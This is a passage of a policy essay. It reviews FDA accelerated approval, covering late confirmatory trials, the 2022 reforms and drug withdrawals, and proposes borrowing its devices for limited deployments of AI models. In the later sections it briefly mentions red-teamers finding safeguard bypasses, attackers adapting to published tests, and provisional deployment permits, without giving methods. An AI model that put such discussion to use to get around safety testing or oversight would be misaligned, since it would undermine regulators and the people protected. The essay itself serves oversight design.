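In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted up to the end of 2021 still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials between five and nearly 12 years late. The government's health insurance programmes had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

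The figure of 35, an eighth of all the approvals, understates the problem. The FDA had granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021, so many trials were not yet due, and the count of overdue trials left out those that had finished late. Of 100 confirmatory trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late, according to a study described by HCPLive.

A 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA asked what the trials showed once they had had time to finish. It followed 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, according to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), the results were:

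| Outcome | Share of the 46 drugs |
|---|---|
| Showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials | 43% |
| Converted to regular approval | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 22% |
| Still waiting for a decision | 15% |

The FDA converted at least nine drugs from accelerated to regular approval without a confirmed improvement in survival or quality of life, partly because many confirmatory trials used another indirect measure. Among 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 40% relied on longer survival and 44% on a longer time before the cancer grew. Most of the others relied on tumour shrinkage.

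The drugs may still have been useful. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides part of its effect on survival. Even a trial that finishes on time can leave the original question open.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access also added about 76,000 years of life in total among the roughly 179,000 older Americans who received cancer drugs through this route between 2012 and 2020. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. Early access can be worthwhile overall even when most of the products add little, so it is important to find out which ones help.

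### Starting the trial before approval

Early access to a drug can prevent the later study that is supposed to justify it, because once the drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Craven (2026) describes a survey of 1,597 people, mostly cancer survivors, about a hypothetical drug with conditional approval. When no such drug was available, 56% said they would probably join a trial, compared with 37% when one was.

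A December 2022 law lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approving the drug. The FDA can also set enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date, and can withdraw approval through a faster procedure if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently. The company must report its progress every 180 days, and the FDA must publish what the company reports.

The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency intends to use its power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, if the company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will meet that date, and if it has begun to enrol patients. Where the FDA expects recruitment to be especially hard after approval,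 it may require full enrolment beforehand. It may make exceptions, such as for very rare diseases or for a vaccine that nobody can test until an outbreak occurs.

Starting the confirmatory trial early probably helps. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Some of this difference may come from the drugs rather than the timing, since companies with a promising drug have more reason to start early. Drugs that turned out to extend life also converted faster, so Tibau and colleagues advise patients and doctors to treat a long delay as a warning.

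The first results since the law passed are encouraging. Ten of 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or complete, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*. The FDA has used the faster procedure in one contested withdrawal, of the cancer drug Pepaxto, which took seven months, compared with 11 months for Avastin under the old rules.

Some required trials are still late. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026, with a median delay of about 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late. The overdue applications in the 2022 count were about 20 months late on average, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag*. A few very late trials can raise an average a great deal, so the improvement is probably smaller than it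 looks. The FDA had also begun to press companies harder in 2021, before the law. It has withdrawn 25 cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six in the previous two decades.

### Five devices that tie access to learning

Accelerated approval uses five mechanisms to get the later study done. A developer or government could build each of them into a limited deployment of an AI model. The last column gives hypothetical examples.

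| Device | In accelerated approval | In a limited deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A question fixed in advance | Do patients who take the drug live longer? | Can hired experts find a universal bypass within 200 hours? |
| A deadline | A completion date agreed with the FDA | Permission ends after 90 days unless someone renews it |
| A named party who must report | The company, every 180 days | The developer, every month, with the number of attacks tried as well as those that worked |
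| An outside judge | The FDA | A government testing centre or independent evaluator |
| A power to withdraw | The FDA's faster procedure | Authority to move the model back to vetted users |

The deadline matters because a drug company has little to gain from finishing its trial. Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing the trial. Each year of delay protects about $40 million in expected sales, while success changes little because the drug is already on the market. Regulators can set generous deadlines. For US cancer drugs approved on trials without a control group, about a third of confirmatory trials have more than five years to finish, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. In 2023, China's regulator proposed a maximum of four years.

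An AI developer in a limited deployment has nearly the opposite incentive. It can sell to only a few customers until the restricted stage ends, so it is more likely to widen access too early than to finish its study too late. A deadline for the study would do little to prevent this. An expiry date would do more, provided that access returned to a safe minimum if the evidence did not arrive. After general release, the developer is in the drug company's position, because any study it still owes can bring it little but bad news.

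Fixing a question in advance helps only if the judge sticks to it. In 2016, the FDA considered Exondys 51, a drug meant to restore a missing protein in patients with a fatal muscle disease. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level to benefit. The trials showed less than 1%, but the agency approved the drug anyway. The company missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. Later, a gene therapy called Elevidys missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the FDA converted its approval to full approval for patients who could still walk, partly because of secondary measures that the trial was not designed to test. Patients' families considered those improvements meaningful, and they may be right, but a judge who picks the measure after seeing the results loses much of the trial's protection. The dispute over Amazon's bypass of Fable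 5 had the same weakness.

These cases seem to be exceptions. The inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three (Fierce Pharma, *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*).

The power to withdraw an approval can work even if the FDA rarely uses it. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, an analysis by the consultancy Precision AQ, found that in 92% of withdrawals the manufacturer gave up the approval voluntarily after the FDA recommended it. When a regulator does use its power, procedure matters as well as speed. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded an abrupt halt to shipments of Elevidys instead of proposing withdrawal in the usual way. Parents protested, and the agency partly reversed its decision. The US government's order against Fable 5 was similarly abrupt. The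 process for Makena failed in the opposite way, because patients kept taking the drug while the company had every chance to object. For a dangerous AI model, the government could suspend access first and hold a prompt hearing afterwards.

The duties apply only to products that enter the provisional route. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of adult cancer approvals. Most were regular approvals, based on surrogate endpoints, for wider uses, so the special duty to confirm a benefit did not apply. If strict reporting rules covered only limited deployments of AI, developers would have a reason to go straight to general release.

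### Proposals to regulate AI like drugs

Several organisations have proposed borrowing from the FDA for AI oversight. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's methods in *Safe before sale* (2023), a report on overseeing general-purpose AI models. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines the lessons and the difficulties, and notes that both industry leaders and regulators were calling for stronger standards in 2023.

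In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), the White House then appeared to soften its position. The June order made review voluntary. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) still argues for mandatory vetting. Sexton also points out that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has a budget of $15 million, which is too small to assess models systematically and would make it a weak outside judge unless it gets more money.

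Most of these proposals resemble ordinary drug approval, which requires proof before release. Critics object that waiting does harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA approved years after Europe did, a delay estimated to have caused thousands of deaths a year. This objection is serious when applied to demands for complete proof, but much weaker when applied to accelerated approval, which exists to avoid such delays. Limited deployment with binding follow-up would be closer to accelerated approval.

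The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that the government would use an FDA for AI to punish companies it dislikes. This fear is hard to dismiss because in 2026 officials influenced access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 without publishing a standard. A public question and a fixed procedure would limit officials' discretion but not remove it.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple version of drug-style approval would fit frontier AI. The regulated product is hard to define, and the possible harms are too uncertain to be given reliable probabilities. Three differences between drugs and AI models are especially important for designing a follow-up study.

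#### Models change quickly

A cancer drug takes a median of about three years to go from accelerated to regular approval, and its molecule stays the same throughout. Anthropic, by contrast, released a successor to Fable 5 less than three months after the original. An AI study that took three years would finish long after users had switched to newer models.

But AI studies can be much faster. Cancer researchers have to wait for tumours to grow or patients to die, whereas the UK AI Security Institute often needed only hours to find a bypass. A regulator could also apply the duty to something that lasts longer than one model, such as the developer's process for testing safeguards, and require a short new test after each major change. A drug's approved use can change too. In the JAMA study, 63% of the converted cancer drugs received regular approval for a different use from the original one,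 often for patients at an earlier stage of the disease.

#### Drugs have no adversaries

People who attack AI models can read about a trial and plan around it, unlike viruses and bacteria, which evolve resistance to drugs without planning. A good trial result therefore becomes weaker evidence of safety over time, even if the model stays the same.

This is a reason not to copy the last step of accelerated approval, the conversion to full approval. Edward Cliff, the senior author of the JAMA study, warns that the FDA gives up much of its leverage at that step, because it then has a harder time getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug. Permission to deploy an AI model could stay provisional for as long as the model is in use, with testers attacking its safeguards again at regular intervals.

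#### Trials have control groups

A confirmatory trial usually assigns patients randomly to the new drug or to something else, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. Most limited deployments, including Project Glasswing, have no such comparison.

Developers can study some questions with controlled experiments. They could give a new model to a random half of a group of security professionals and an older one to the rest, then compare the flaws each half finds. They could also assign stricter and looser misuse classifiers to customers at random, to measure how much legitimate work each interrupts.

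This method doesn't work for serious misuse. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, as in the earlier example, each group of a million users would contain about ten attackers. Even if three succeeded in one group and one in the other, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment would also endanger people who had never agreed to take part, since an attacker's victims may not be users. Hired attackers can try the same tasks against two versions of the safeguards without harming anyone.

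Some researchers think evidence from ordinary use can replace part of a trial. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients did better on most of the drugs studied than on existing treatments. Three of the four authors work for the drug company Genentech, and patients who receive a new drug may differ from those who don't.

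Evidence from patient records conflicted with trial results for the liver drug Ocaliva. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in 2016. By 2024, its confirmatory trials had failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants, although a comparison with the records of untreated patients made it look beneficial. The FDA refused to grant full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025, the FDA identified further safety concerns and asked the company to withdraw the drug, and the company did.
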